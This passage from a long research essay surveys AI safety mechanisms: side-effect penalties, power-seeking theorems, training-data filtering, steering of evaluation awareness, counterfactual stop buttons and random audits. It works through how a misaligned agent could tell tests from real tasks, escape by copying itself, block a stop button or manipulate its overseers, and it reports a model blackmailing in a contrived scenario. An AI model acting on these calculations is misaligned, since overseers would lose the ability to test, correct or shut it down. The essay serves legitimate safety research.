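| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The figures are average incidents per episode. The last row is the most relevant to larger systems because exact calculation ran out of memory when the coin game had three boxes instead of two.

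Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of living cells grow and die. The method needed only one auxiliary goal, learned from random exploration. In the task where new cells appeared at random, the agent caused 39 per cent as many side effects as an ordinary learner and earned 111 per cent as much reward. In another task it avoided only a quarter of the side effects, and when the penalty weight λ was too large it stopped moving.

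For agents built on language models, researchers have mostly handled irreversible actions by other means. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes tests that swap real tools for simulated ones, and guards that block an agent's requests when the results would be hard to reverse. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the structure of attainable utility preservation but replace the auxiliary goals with overseers' scores. They raise λ after each bad outcome and lower it after safe ones. This method controls the average rate of harm, so it suits frequent, minor mistakes better than a disaster that can happen only once.

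### What learning does to the caution

The forest owner is careful because of what she believes, whereas an agent with one of these three penalties is careful because its reward includes the penalty. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli say that λ loosely expresses the designers' belief about how badly they may have specified the task. This doubt is the designers', and the agent cannot resolve it by learning more. If the agent found out that nobody cared about the vase, it would still lose reward for breaking it.

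The future-task reward shows how easily this could change. Suppose a fifth of the possible tasks need the vase, β is 1, and walking round the vase reduces task reward by 0.05. Breaking it would lose 0.2 in future-task reward, so the robot walks round. Krakovna and colleagues give every goal state the same probability and never revise it, so the robot will still walk round after years of service. If F were the robot's belief about its next job, the robot might become 99 per cent sure that the job didn't involve the vase. Breaking the vase would then lose only 0.01, so the robot would take the shorter path and break it. A misspecified prior over tasks would undermine the robot's caution in the same way that a misspecified prior over preferences undermines deference.

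Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights F from human feedback. This makes sense because an agent using equal weights would protect the exact position of a crumb as carefully as a vase. But with learned weights, it would protect only what the learning process has found to be important. Designers could learn the weights once and then freeze them, which would keep the agent's caution from fading further but would also preserve any mistakes in the weights.

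Learning about the physical world is less of a problem, since all three penalties depend on an accurate picture of what the agent can undo. A robot that learns to mend vases can reasonably be less careful with them, and one that learns that a chemical never leaves the groundwater should be more careful with it.

A fixed penalty also fails when the reward is large enough to outweigh it. A penalty of 5 protects the forest from an agent that would gain 4 by clearing it, but not from a more capable one that could gain 10. In the future-task experiments, Krakovna and colleagues set β as high as they could without stopping the agent from completing its task. They would have to repeat this for each new task, and a more capable agent will find more plans whose reward exceeds the penalty.

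### Whose options, and how much power

Relative reachability, future tasks and attainable utility preservation all measure what the agent itself can do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this point about the last two. If a robot locked a family's belongings in a warehouse that only the robot could open, it could still arrange them in any way. Relative reachability would therefore hardly penalise it, although the family would have lost nearly all its options.

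An agent that looks after its own options may also look after them too well. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from state s onwards, γ is the weight it gives each step relative to the one before, and E averages over possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s. Suppose the reward in each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is shut down for ever then has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can choose between two states to stay in, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With nine states, it is 9/10.

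"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves theorems about which actions are optimal when the rewards in any reward function are shuffled among states. Suppose one action leads to a set of possible futures that contains a relabelled copy of the futures another action leads to, and the two sets are suitably separate. Then at least as many of the shuffled reward functions make the first action optimal as make the second optimal. For example, suppose an agent cares only about where it ends up, and it can end up shut down or in any of 999 other states. If all 1,000 states have different rewards, shutdown has the highest reward in one out of every thousand shuffles, and in the rest the agent does best by staying on.

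The theorem doesn't require anyone to be uncertain, because it covers the shuffled versions of a single, known reward function. It assumes that the environment is finite, that the agent can fully observe it, and that the agent acts optimally. Turner, Smith and colleagues expect the main conclusions to generalise, but they only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense.

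An agent that is unsure of its own future goals has a more direct reason to seek power. If it will learn later which reward function to maximise, the value of a state is how well the agent could do from there, averaged over the functions it considers possible. This is nearly the definition of power. The agent then has the same reason to acquire money and computers, and to stay switched on, as it has to leave a vase intact. The robot in the off-switch game could accept shutdown because switching off was better than a harmful action, but for an agent waiting to learn its goals, shutdown may mean failing to achieve any of them. A penalty on gains in ability, as in attainable utility preservation, counteracts this incentive to seek power, but the agent's uncertainty does not.

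Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that the theorems predict much about real agents. One of his objections replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has 1,000 states and the world outside offers ten, 99 per cent of the ways to shuffle rewards among the states put the highest reward in Dreamland. Either designers can make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike, in which case we can learn little about shutdown by counting states either. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on its actual values, not shuffled versions of them.

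These objections are strong against counting reward functions but weaker against the agent that is unsure of its goals. That agent weighs the possibilities by its own belief, and splitting one worthless state into a thousand does not change what it believes the state is worth. Another of Thorstad's points applies to both agents. An agent can value options and still value them far too little to disempower humanity for them, just as most people who like money don't rob banks. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a more general version of the thesis but concludes that it is more likely to predict the behaviour of agents that have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. If so, studying today's weaker agents may reveal little about the motive to seek power.

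### Keeping people's options open

Designers could have the agent preserve other people's options instead of its own. *Be Considerate* (2021) adds to the agent's reward an estimate of how well others in the environment will be able to do in future. Other researchers have used empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions can influence what happens next. Turner, Smith and colleagues cite experiments in which agents became adversaries when they minimised a human player's empowerment and were helpful when they maximised it. But empowerment measures only how much a person can do, regardless of which things they can do. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that destroys a vase but leaves something else in exchange, so total empowerment may not change.

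Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed a more elaborate measure in 2025. Their AI estimates how well each person could pursue a wide range of possible goals, allowing for people's limited rationality. It combines these estimates into a total that gives extra weight to people with little power and penalizes risk. It favours actions that raise this total but doesn't always pick the highest-scoring one, for much the same reason that a quantilizer doesn't.

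An AI that maximises people's power never has to find out which goals they actually have, so its respect for their options doesn't depend on its remaining uncertain about those goals. It could still be badly wrong about what people are able to do. A person who could in theory leave a job or a country may in practice be stuck there, and an AI with a poor model of people would count an option that doesn't exist. People also close off options on purpose, for example by marrying or by giving a friend their cigarettes to hide. The AI would have to treat the ability to make a binding commitment as a power too, or it would keep getting in their way.

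If the designers add any of these measures to a task reward, a valuable enough task could justify taking options away from people. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* avoids this by applying a limit on harm to people first, then letting the agent choose among the remaining actions according to its own objective. A larger reward cannot override this limit, but the designers must decide in advance what counts as acceptable.

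### Would an uncertain AI spare humanity?

Few things are as irreversible as human extinction, so an AI that has taken over the world but is unsure what it will value later might keep people alive for the same reason the owner keeps the forest. Turchin applied a version of this argument to an AI that is unsure what its simulators want.

The forest calculation shows when the argument for waiting works. Suppose the AI gets a utility of 1 by using everything on Earth immediately. If it waits until it knows its own values, it gets 2 if living people matter to those values and slightly less than 1 if they don't. If waiting loses only the millionth of its resources that Turchin suggested, the AI should wait as long as the probability that people will matter is above about one in a million. The argument is appealing because such a small probability is enough.

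The AI may lose far more than that by waiting if people can still fight back or build a rival AI. It also has an easier way to keep its options open than sparing everyone, because part of what it stands to lose is information. It could scan some brains, store genomes and libraries, or keep a few survivors, and restore humanity later if it wanted to. If this has probability f of recovering everything the AI cared about, sparing everyone adds only a fraction 1 − f of the original benefit.

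| Loss from waiting | Threshold with no stored records | Threshold if records would be 99% likely to suffice |
|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% |

The AI spares people if the probability that it will come to value them is above the threshold. With a 1 per cent loss and good records, it has to think this more likely than not.

However, an AI that doesn't know what it will value can't be sure that it is recording the right things, so the uncertainty that gives it a reason to spare people also gives it a reason to distrust its records. Records also don't capture how a living society would have developed. Thorstad reports a related argument from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering humans might itself close off options by leaving the AI with fewer agents to interact with. These considerations lower f, perhaps by a lot, but f is the AI's own estimate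 and would probably rise as the AI got better at scanning and simulation.

Even if the argument succeeds, it protects only what the AI might want from people, which a small population in a reserve with no say over its future could provide. The protection also lasts only while the AI is uncertain about its values. An AI that was built with a definite goal in which people play no part, or has since settled on one, sets p to zero and has no reason to wait.

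## Withholding or overriding what the agent knows

Learning weakens several of the guarantees described so far, so designers might try to limit it. Chen and colleagues do this by erasing an agent's memory between tests. Designers could also make a robot distrust its evidence about people, leave documents out of a model's training data, or alter the model's internal activity while it runs. A different approach lets the agent learn everything but has it plan as if something false were true.

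### Making a robot doubt its evidence

If a robot defers because it is unsure what people want, making it less sure should make it defer more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulation where a designer programs a robot for a customer she has never met. She knows how tastes vary among customers, and the robot will get a noisy hint about its own customer's taste. She can make the robot less sure by programming it to treat the hint as noisier than it is.

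The extra doubt strengthened the robot's incentive to wait for the human, but the robot was most valuable to the customer when the variance of its belief equalled that of the correct Bayesian posterior. The simulation also compared robots with one, four and eight available actions. The more actions a robot had, the more value it lost for the same incentive to wait.

A version of the hotel example shows where the loss comes from. Rob can propose either a quiet hotel or a central one to Alice, who never errs when she accepts or refuses. Before he gets any hints, Rob expects the quiet hotel to be worth 10 to her and the central one 0, each with a standard deviation of 10. The hints suggest 10 for the quiet hotel and 30 for the central one, and their errors also have a standard deviation of 10.

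| Error Rob assumes in the hints | Rob's estimate, quiet hotel | Rob's estimate, central hotel | Rob proposes | Rob's incentive to wait | Average value to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 10 | 15 | Central | 0.04 | 15.04 |
| 30 | 10 | 3 | Quiet | 0.71 | 10.25 |

The doubtful Rob has a much stronger reason to ask, but it asks about the wrong hotel. Alice can refuse the quiet hotel but can't accept the central one, because Rob never mentions it. Adding more hotels gives Rob more chances to leave out the best one.

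The extra doubt also fades as Rob gets more hints. If Rob can revise its assumption about the errors, ten independent hints about the same hotel would probably be enough to show that the assumption is wrong. Their spread would typically be about 10, and if the errors really had a standard deviation of 30, a spread that small would occur only about once in 1,800 times. If the designers fix the assumption so that Rob can't revise it, Rob has no motive to remove it, since it sees nothing wrong. But Rob still learns from the hints, and tripling the assumed error only means that it needs nine times as many to become equally sure. The doubt would be permanent only if the designers made Rob ignore the hints, and Rob would then be of little use to anyone.

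### Leaving documents out of the training data

Language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, in which they learn to predict text, and some of that text describes how developers train and test models. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) proposes that laboratories filter out details of specific training environments, evaluations and oversight mechanisms when they train potentially dangerous models. This would make it less useful for a model to "metagame", or reason about how people are grading and watching it instead of about the task. Cam is confident that filtering would help somewhat, but says the case relies heavily on intuition and conceptual argument. Experiments are under way.

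It is better to filter out the details of tests than every mention of them, because deterrence requires the model to know that tests happen but not what they look like. If filtering raised the share of tests a model fails to recognise from 1 to 20 per cent, and the model never mistook real tasks for tests, its operators could deter it with a twentieth as many tests.

The best evidence on whether filtering works comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about biology that people might misuse from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their stronger filter removed about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. The resulting models knew far less about the removed subject than models trained on unfiltered data, and did as well on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further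 training on the removed subject, more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining withstood.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared filtering individual tokens (words and fragments of words) with filtering whole documents. At the largest size, a model trained without the medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole documents removed instead, the fraction was about a thirtieth. Both methods had a greater effect on larger models, which is encouraging for anyone worried that filtering would work less well as models grow. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions more readily than an unfiltered model, so a model can learn how to respond to questions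 on a subject without knowing it well.

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models resist retraining. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the missing information doesn't by itself explain this resistance, and that harmless data can still support the removed ability.

### Could a model work out what is missing?

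A filter always misses something. In 2025 Anthropic used a classifier to remove hazardous information about weapons from pretraining data. The classifier scored 0.94 out of 1 on a measure combining missed documents and false alarms, and a more accurate one was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. Even a little leftover data can matter. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from the small amounts quoted in English documents.

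A model can also infer a fact that no single document contains by combining hints from several. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes models trained on the distances between an unnamed city and various known ones. A model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, without examples in the prompt or written reasoning. This inference was unreliable, especially for smaller models and complicated structures, but current models are far better at most kinds of inference than those from 2024.

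A model can probably reconstruct the details of tests more easily than facts about biology, because a test contains evidence about itself. A model that has never read about honeypots may still find it odd that a password sits next to the one file it mustn't open. Reinforcement learning also gives a model direct experience of being graded, which filtering pretraining text can't remove. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) found GLM-5.3 reasoning about its later training even in environments that mention neither training nor future models. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that this reasoning grew out of metagaming and reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. If so, filtering the pretraining data might remove some of what the model knows about training but leave its habit of thinking about it.

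O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. The name of a benchmark or the wording of a grader's instructions is precise knowledge, but a model's recognition of new tests may depend more on a general sense that a situation looks staged.

Tendencies are also hard to remove by filtering later training data. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns from example answers, often written by another model. They traced two bad habits of a version of Google's Gemini, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived scenario, largely to the model that had written the examples. Having a different model answer some small sets of prompts removed the habits, but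 dropping those prompts from the training data did not.

The simplest way for an agent to get around a filter is to look up the facts. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained could still use the removed information when a passage containing it appeared in the prompt. An agent with a search engine could therefore read about its own tests while taking them. Its operators could block the relevant pages, but they would also have to block discussions of those pages, and an agent that does software or research work may need much of that material.

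Filtering also makes a model less useful for safety research. *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) considers the objection that many alignment plans rely on AI systems to do alignment research, and that a model that saw no such research in training would do this badly. The essay suggests training on filtered data first, checking that the model is safe, and only then teaching it the research. This is sensible if the checks are good, but the extra training slightly changes the model after it has been checked and teaches it what the filter was meant to keep from it.

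Designers could go further and teach a model falsehoods. O'Brien and colleagues tried this by adding documents rewritten with incorrect biology to the training data. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology tests. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better, and were too disconnected to give them a coherent false picture. A more careful set of falsehoods might work, but the documents would have to agree with each other and with whatever the model could check.

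### Changing the model's internal signals

Unlike a filter, which is applied before training, activation steering changes a trained model by adding a pattern to its internal activity while it writes. Developers could use it to make the model behave as though nobody were testing it, if they can find the pattern that represents testing.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this pattern in six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in a detail such as whether the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences in the model's activity across the pairs to get a direction, then scored other prompts by how far the model's activity lay along that direction.

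At each model's best layer, this score separated benchmark questions from real conversations, though far from perfectly. Given one of each, it would rank them correctly more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The benchmark questions differed from the conversations in topic, style and length, although the two items in each pair used to find the direction did not.

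The models rarely mentioned being tested. A judge model looking for signs of awareness gave a score of zero to at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers. The internal score hardly predicted which answers would contain such signs, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model.

Two of the six were Olmo models, whose developers publish checkpoints from several stages of training. The distinction was already present in the base models, which had only been pretrained. Fine-tuning on example answers made it clearer, and later stages barely changed its direction. This fits Cam's view that pretraining data is a good place to intervene, but only loosely, because a base model could learn to distinguish benchmark questions from chat by training on a lot of both, without any text about how developers test models.

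Heidari and colleagues then steered four of the models towards "evaluation". The judge scored awareness from 0 to 3, and the largest increases in the average score were:

| Model | Largest increase in stated awareness |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | about 1.5 |
| Olmo3-7B Think | about 0.7 |
| Olmo3-32B Think | about 0.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | Irregular, with many empty answers |

The direction therefore influences what models say about being tested. But developers would mostly want to steer towards "deployment", and doing so didn't reliably lower the scores, which were already near zero. The judge also scored only what the models said about tests, not how safely they behaved, so the experiment doesn't show whether steering would expose hidden misbehaviour.

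Other experiments did measure behaviour. In 2025, Hua and colleagues, whose method of finding the direction Heidari and colleagues reused, trained a model to write code differently when it thought it was being tested. Steering made it write as it would in deployment, even when the prompt contained a cue it had learned to associate with tests. The same year, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that suppressing some of the model's internal representations of being tested made it misbehave more often. Such results help auditors because they suggest that the model's good behaviour in unsteered tests depended partly on its suspicion that it was being tested. But steering can also damage a model in other ways, as the empty answers from Qwen3-32B show, which makes the results harder to interpret. An auditor would want to compare them with the effect of steering equally strongly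 in a random direction.

In an audit, the altered belief only has to last as long as the test, and a model with no access to its own weights or activity can do little to reverse it. A permanent safeguard would be harder. Developers might steer a deployed model so that it always suspected a test, but Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that a model that misunderstands a test's purpose will do worse work. The model might also notice the steering. Fornasiere and colleagues reported in 2026 that language models can recognise some kinds of noise added to their activations.

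Brazilek and Ornament propose making real deployments look more like safety tests, rather than changing the model. A covertly misaligned model might assume by default that it is in a test and misbehave only once it is sure that it isn't, so they want to make it harder for the model to be sure. The model's doubt would then be reasonable, which is an advantage over steering.

But it is hard to create much doubt this way. Suppose that every test contains some telltale oddity, and that everything else a model has seen is 1,000 times as likely in a real task as in a test. If the operators plant the same oddity in half of all real tasks, a model that sees it should still think that its evidence as a whole is 500 times as likely in a real task. The planted clue doesn't remove the evidence that tests fail to imitate, and it could lead a well-behaved model to dismiss a real emergency as staged.

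### The reason to undo it

Good's theorem implies that an agent should be willing to give something up for information that could change its choice.

Suppose that one task in ten is real and the rest are tests. As before, a misaligned agent gains 1 by betraying its operators in a real task and loses 10 by doing so in a test. It behaves as long as it can't tell which tasks are real. If it could, it would betray its operators in every real task and gain 0.1 per task on average, or 1,000 over 10,000 tasks. A search that it thought had only a 1 per cent chance of revealing how to tell real tasks from tests would be worth 10 to it, so the ignorance that makes the agent behave also gives it a strong motive to search.

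An agent with good aims can also have this motive. If Rob came to suspect that its designers had made it too doubtful, an agent in its position that wanted to serve Alice would look into it, because finding out would let it propose the central hotel, which is worth nearly 5 more to her. Designers who see an agent probing the limits of its knowledge therefore can't conclude much about its goals from the probing alone. If an agent would behave the same way in tests and real tasks, it has no use for knowing which is which, so it has no reason to uncover the difference when designers hide it.

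An agent needs some reason to suspect that something has been hidden from it, because a model doesn't automatically notice what a filter has removed. But developers publish papers about filtering and steering, and a model that knows about these practices can consider whether they were used on it. Hiding those papers would require another filter, which would also have to be kept secret.

### What deceiving models does to trust

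People may sometimes need a model to believe them, but frequent tests that would deter a misaligned model from misbehaving can also lead a model to ignore true warnings. Suppose operators tell a model that a fault is about to ruin a factory and ask it to halt production. Halting loses 1 if the warning is false and saves 50 if it is true. If the operators have used the same message in 99 tests for every real emergency, the model should give it a 1 per cent chance of being true. On average, halting then saves 0.5 and loses 0.99, so a model that cares about the factory keeps it running even when the warning is true.

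Promises have the same problem. Developers might offer to preserve a model, or to give weight to its wishes, if it admits that its aims differ from theirs. The offer can work only if the model believes it. One deceptive test may do little harm, but accounts of such tests end up in later models' training data, so developers acquire a reputation even with models that were not part of those tests.

The usual defence is that people accept some deception in a good cause. Companies send fake phishing emails to their own staff, and most employees don't stop believing what their employer tells them. But staff know roughly what the company is prepared to fake, and they have other ways to check what it says. Developers could similarly tell models that some tasks are tests, without saying which, and keep certain channels or kinds of statement free of deception. This would still deter misbehaviour, as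 long as the model can't tell tests from real tasks. It is less helpful for finding out how a model behaves when it feels sure that nobody is watching.

Filtering damages trust less than planting false documents or altering a model's beliefs, because leaving something out doesn't assert anything untrue. But a model that learns its developers removed facts about its own situation may reasonably suspect other omissions.

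### Acting as if something false were true

An agent's beliefs affect its behaviour only through the calculation that selects its actions. Designers can therefore leave the beliefs accurate and change the calculation.

Stuart Armstrong's "counterfactual oracle" is an early example. Although an oracle only answers questions, its answers can influence the world. Suppose an oracle forecasts a company's share price and its designers penalise it by the square of its error. The price will be about 100, with a standard deviation of 5, if nobody reads a forecast or if people read a forecast of 100. If people read a forecast of zero, they will panic and the company will collapse. An ordinary oracle expects a penalty of 25 for forecasting 100 and none for forecasting zero, so it forecasts zero.

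After Armstrong's oracle answers, a random device erases, say, one answer in a hundred before anybody reads it, and the designers score only the erased answers. A forecast of zero has an expected penalty of 0.01 × (100² + 5²), or about 100, and a forecast of 100 has an expected penalty of 0.25, so the oracle forecasts 100. It may know that people will probably read its answer and exactly how they would panic, but the panic never affects its score.

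The chance of erasure multiplies both penalties, so the oracle would make the same choice even if that chance were one in a million. But if the chance were zero, both penalties would vanish and the oracle would have no reason to prefer either forecast. The oracle must therefore be unable to find out in advance whether the device will erase its answer. This is much easier to arrange than hiding a test, because the device can choose at random after the oracle has finished.

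With this design, users lose one answer in a hundred. The oracle also describes a world in which nobody has read its answer, so it can't predict, for example, how many people will leave town after seeing its flood forecast.

Koen Holtman extended the idea to agents that act, in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021). The agent learns an accurate world model. From this, the system builds a second model, the planning world, which differs from reality in ways the designers choose. The agent works out the best action in the planning world, then takes that action in the real one. Holtman uses this to design safety mechanisms, including an emergency stop button.

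Suppose a robot's remaining work is worth 50, and there is a 30 per cent chance that people will press its stop button before it starts. Blocking the button would reduce that value by 1. In the planning world, nobody ever presses the button.

| | Leave the button alone | Block it |
|---|---|---|
| According to the accurate model | 35 | 49 |
| In the planning world | 50 | 49 |

An ordinary agent would block the button, but Holtman's agent leaves it alone even though its world model correctly predicts that people may well press it. The margin of 1 doesn't depend on how likely they are to press it, so the agent can keep improving its estimate of that likelihood without becoming more dangerous in this respect.

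The agent also has no reason to undo the arrangement. In the planning world, news about whether people intend to press the button would never change the best action, so the agent would give up no utility to get it. If the agent could rewrite itself to plan with its accurate model, it would judge that change by the planning world too, where the new version would lose 1 unit of utility by blocking a button that nobody presses. The agent has no false belief that it might want to correct, and it can read its own design without learning anything that changes its choice.

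However, a margin of 1 is small. If the robot could gain 2 by using the button's wiring for something else, it would dismantle the button, like the robots in Carey's examples that had a small incentive to bypass theirs. It also has no reason to repair a broken button. And because it plans as if nobody will stop it, it may choose a method that is dangerous to interrupt, such as lifting a heavy beam over a busy pavement. Designers could add a penalty for each of these problems, but only if they anticipated it.

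The approach also needs a system with a separate planning step that its designers can run on a description of a different world. Current language models have no obvious component of this kind. A developer can tell one to act as if nobody will shut it down, but nothing prevents the model from using all the other information it has.

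## Uncertainty that learning cannot remove, and preferences that need none

Holtman's agent has an accurate model of the world but plans with a false one. Designers can also let an agent plan with everything it knows. They can make its payoff depend on an event that hasn't happened yet, or give it preferences under which it has no reason to resist people, however certain it is.

### Audits drawn after the act

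In an inspection game, one player decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to check. Game theorists have used it to study arms control and tax audits. Suppose an agent gains 1 by breaking a rule if nobody audits the case, and loses k if somebody does. If the operators audit a share p of all cases, breaking the rule is worth

(1 − p) − pk

to the agent, which is negative when p is above 1/(1 + k). For k = 9, the operators need to audit just over 10 per cent of cases.

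They can publish this rate and even the code that picks the cases. If the draw happens after the act and uses an unpredictable source, such as radioactive decay, the agent cannot find out in advance whether they will audit a particular case. An agent facing hidden tests could look for differences between the tests and real tasks, but here there are none to find, because every task is real and any of them could be drawn. At an audit rate of 20 per cent, the agent expects to lose 1 by breaking the rule, and learning more about the audits won't change that.

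Learning can still weaken the scheme by helping the agent hide what it did. If audits catch only half of the violations in the cases they examine, the operators need to audit 20 per cent of cases. If audits catch only one in twenty, even auditing every case is not enough.

The operators must also keep auditing when they find nothing wrong. Suppose an audit costs them 1 and catching a violation saves them 50. If the agent always behaves, they gain nothing by auditing, so they stop, and the agent then has no reason to behave. Without a commitment, the agent in equilibrium breaks the rule 2 per cent of the time, just often enough to make auditing worthwhile. Committing to an audit rate slightly above 10 per cent removes these violations. A company could probably keep this promise more easily than a promise to run a random number of tests, which might require it to deploy an untested agent.

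The penalty has to come after the act, which limits what audits can deter. Suppose an agent can copy itself to servers its operators don't control, and that doing so puts it out of their reach 95 per cent of the time. If it gains 1 by escaping and loses 9 when penalised, it expects 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 from trying, even if the operators audit every case.

Harm that people can't undo raises a separate problem. The threat of punishment might deter an agent from poisoning a reservoir if the operators could still punish it afterwards, but if the threat fails, an audit that finds the poison comes too late to prevent the harm. The operators could hold risky actions in a queue and audit them before they take effect. But auditing only 10 per cent would still let nine out of ten harmful actions through, so they have to check every action that could cause irreversible harm.

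### Behaviour that fits any preferences

An agent might also remain uncertain about what people want, even after it has learned everything it can from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an agent that can predict exactly what a person would do in every situation. To infer her preferences, it must split her behaviour into what she wants and how she turns those wants into choices. They show that behaviour alone doesn't determine the split.

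Suppose that Alice picks salad when she orders lunch a day ahead and cake when she orders at the counter. Her assistant Rob knows this pattern perfectly. At least five explanations fit it:

| What Alice wants | How she chooses | What Rob should bring her at the counter |
|---|---|---|
| Salad when ordering ahead, cake at the counter | Always picks what she wants | Cake |
| Cake when ordering ahead, salad at the counter | Always picks what she doesn't want | Salad |
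| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed habit | Either |
| Salad | Well when ordering ahead, badly when tempted at the counter | Salad |
| Cake | Badly when ordering ahead, well at the counter | Cake |

More lunches won't help Rob decide among the five explanations, because they all predict the same choices. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that any preferences can be made to fit any behaviour. The proof is trivial, since one possible way of choosing is to do the same thing whatever one wants.

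Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Every explanation has to reproduce Alice's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The first three in the table add almost nothing to that description. The fourth, which many people would find most natural, must also specify when Alice is tempted and how strongly. An explanation gets longer with each such detail. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

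The fifth explanation reverses both what Alice wants and when she chooses badly. In a program, that takes little more than adding two minus signs to the fourth explanation, the sensible one. An agent that preferred short programs would therefore hardly distinguish the two, and it would favour the silly explanations over the sensible one.

The argument has some gaps. Program length depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could make the right explanation the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer, and they support this with qualitative arguments. But the basic difficulty doesn't depend on their conjecture, because the five explanations fit equally well however long they are.

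This uncertainty remains even if Rob has a perfect model of Alice's behaviour, but it may not give Rob the reason to defer to her that the off-switch game needs. Suppose Rob is considering bringing her salad at the counter. It assigns a 60 per cent probability that she really wants salad, in which case bringing it is worth 10 to her, and a 40 per cent probability that she really wants cake, in which case bringing salad is worth −10. Rob also knows that she will refuse the salad if it asks, since both explanations predict that. Asking is therefore worth 0, while bringing the salad without asking has an expected value of 2.

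So Rob brings the salad without asking. The robot is far from certain, with a standard deviation of 9.8 around a best guess of 2, but it would learn nothing from her refusal. In the theorem for the off-switch game, the robot's uncertainty is multiplied by the rate at which the human becomes more willing to allow better actions. As far as Rob can tell, that rate is zero here. If Rob thought there was only a 40 per cent chance that she wanted salad, it wouldn't bring any, but the reason would be its prior, not her objection.

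Designers could add what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, for example that people's considered choices reveal more about their preferences than their impulsive ones. Alice's behaviour would then be evidence of what she wants, and Rob might have a reason to ask her, though that reason would weaken as Rob learned. Either way, what Rob does depends on what its designers built in.

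Extreme caution doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result that for any policy, including doing nothing, there is a possible reward function under which the robot falls short of the best policy by at least half of the greatest possible shortfall. They are still hopeful that a few normative assumptions would be enough, because people often agree about what others want and so must already share some of these assumptions.

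### When human override is only a cost

If designers can't rely on an agent's uncertainty, they need to know what an agent without it would do. *The Veto Variable*, a 2026 paper, argues that human override hinders such an agent under almost any goal. It calls an agent's goal settled if the agent sees no benefit in correction, because it doesn't think people can teach it anything about its goal and doesn't expect them to catch its mistakes. If people override this agent with probability v, and an override would lose it L on average, the possibility of override reduces what it expects to achieve by vL.

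With v = 0.3 and L = 80, this is 24 units. The agent would benefit if people became less likely to intervene, but trying to bring this about could backfire. Suppose it could run a campaign to reassure its overseers. The campaign would take effort worth 1 and have a 50 per cent chance of recovering 10 units. It would also have a 5 per cent chance of provoking an intervention that loses 90 units, compared with the 24 the agent already expects to lose. The campaign is then worth

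0.5 × 10 − 1 − 0.05 × (90 − 24) = 0.7

If the chance of provoking an intervention were 10 per cent, the campaign would be worth −2.6 and the agent would comply. The argument therefore establishes an incentive but doesn't predict what any particular agent will do.

Giving the agent a benevolent goal only partly removes this incentive. An agent that wants people to flourish has no reason to kill them, but it may still gain by manipulating the few who can override it. *The Veto Variable* puts the staff of the leading laboratories and their regulators at roughly 20,000 people out of 8.1 billion, or about 2.5 in a million. Suppose the agent's goal is to maximize the sum of everyone's welfare, and manipulation harms only these overseers. Even destroying their welfare completely would lower the total by only about 2.5 millionths, so this harm would not deter the agent from manipulation that otherwise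 raised the total by more than that.

That figure depends heavily on how the goal counts welfare. If everyone is worse off when the overseers are manipulated, or if the goal forbids manipulation outright, the small number of overseers no longer matters. The calculation also assumes a system that affects all of humanity. In a town of 10,000 people with 200 overseers, the same harm could deter manipulation worth up to 2 per cent of the goal. So designers who want a benevolent agent to respect oversight should make it value people's informed control, not only their welfare.

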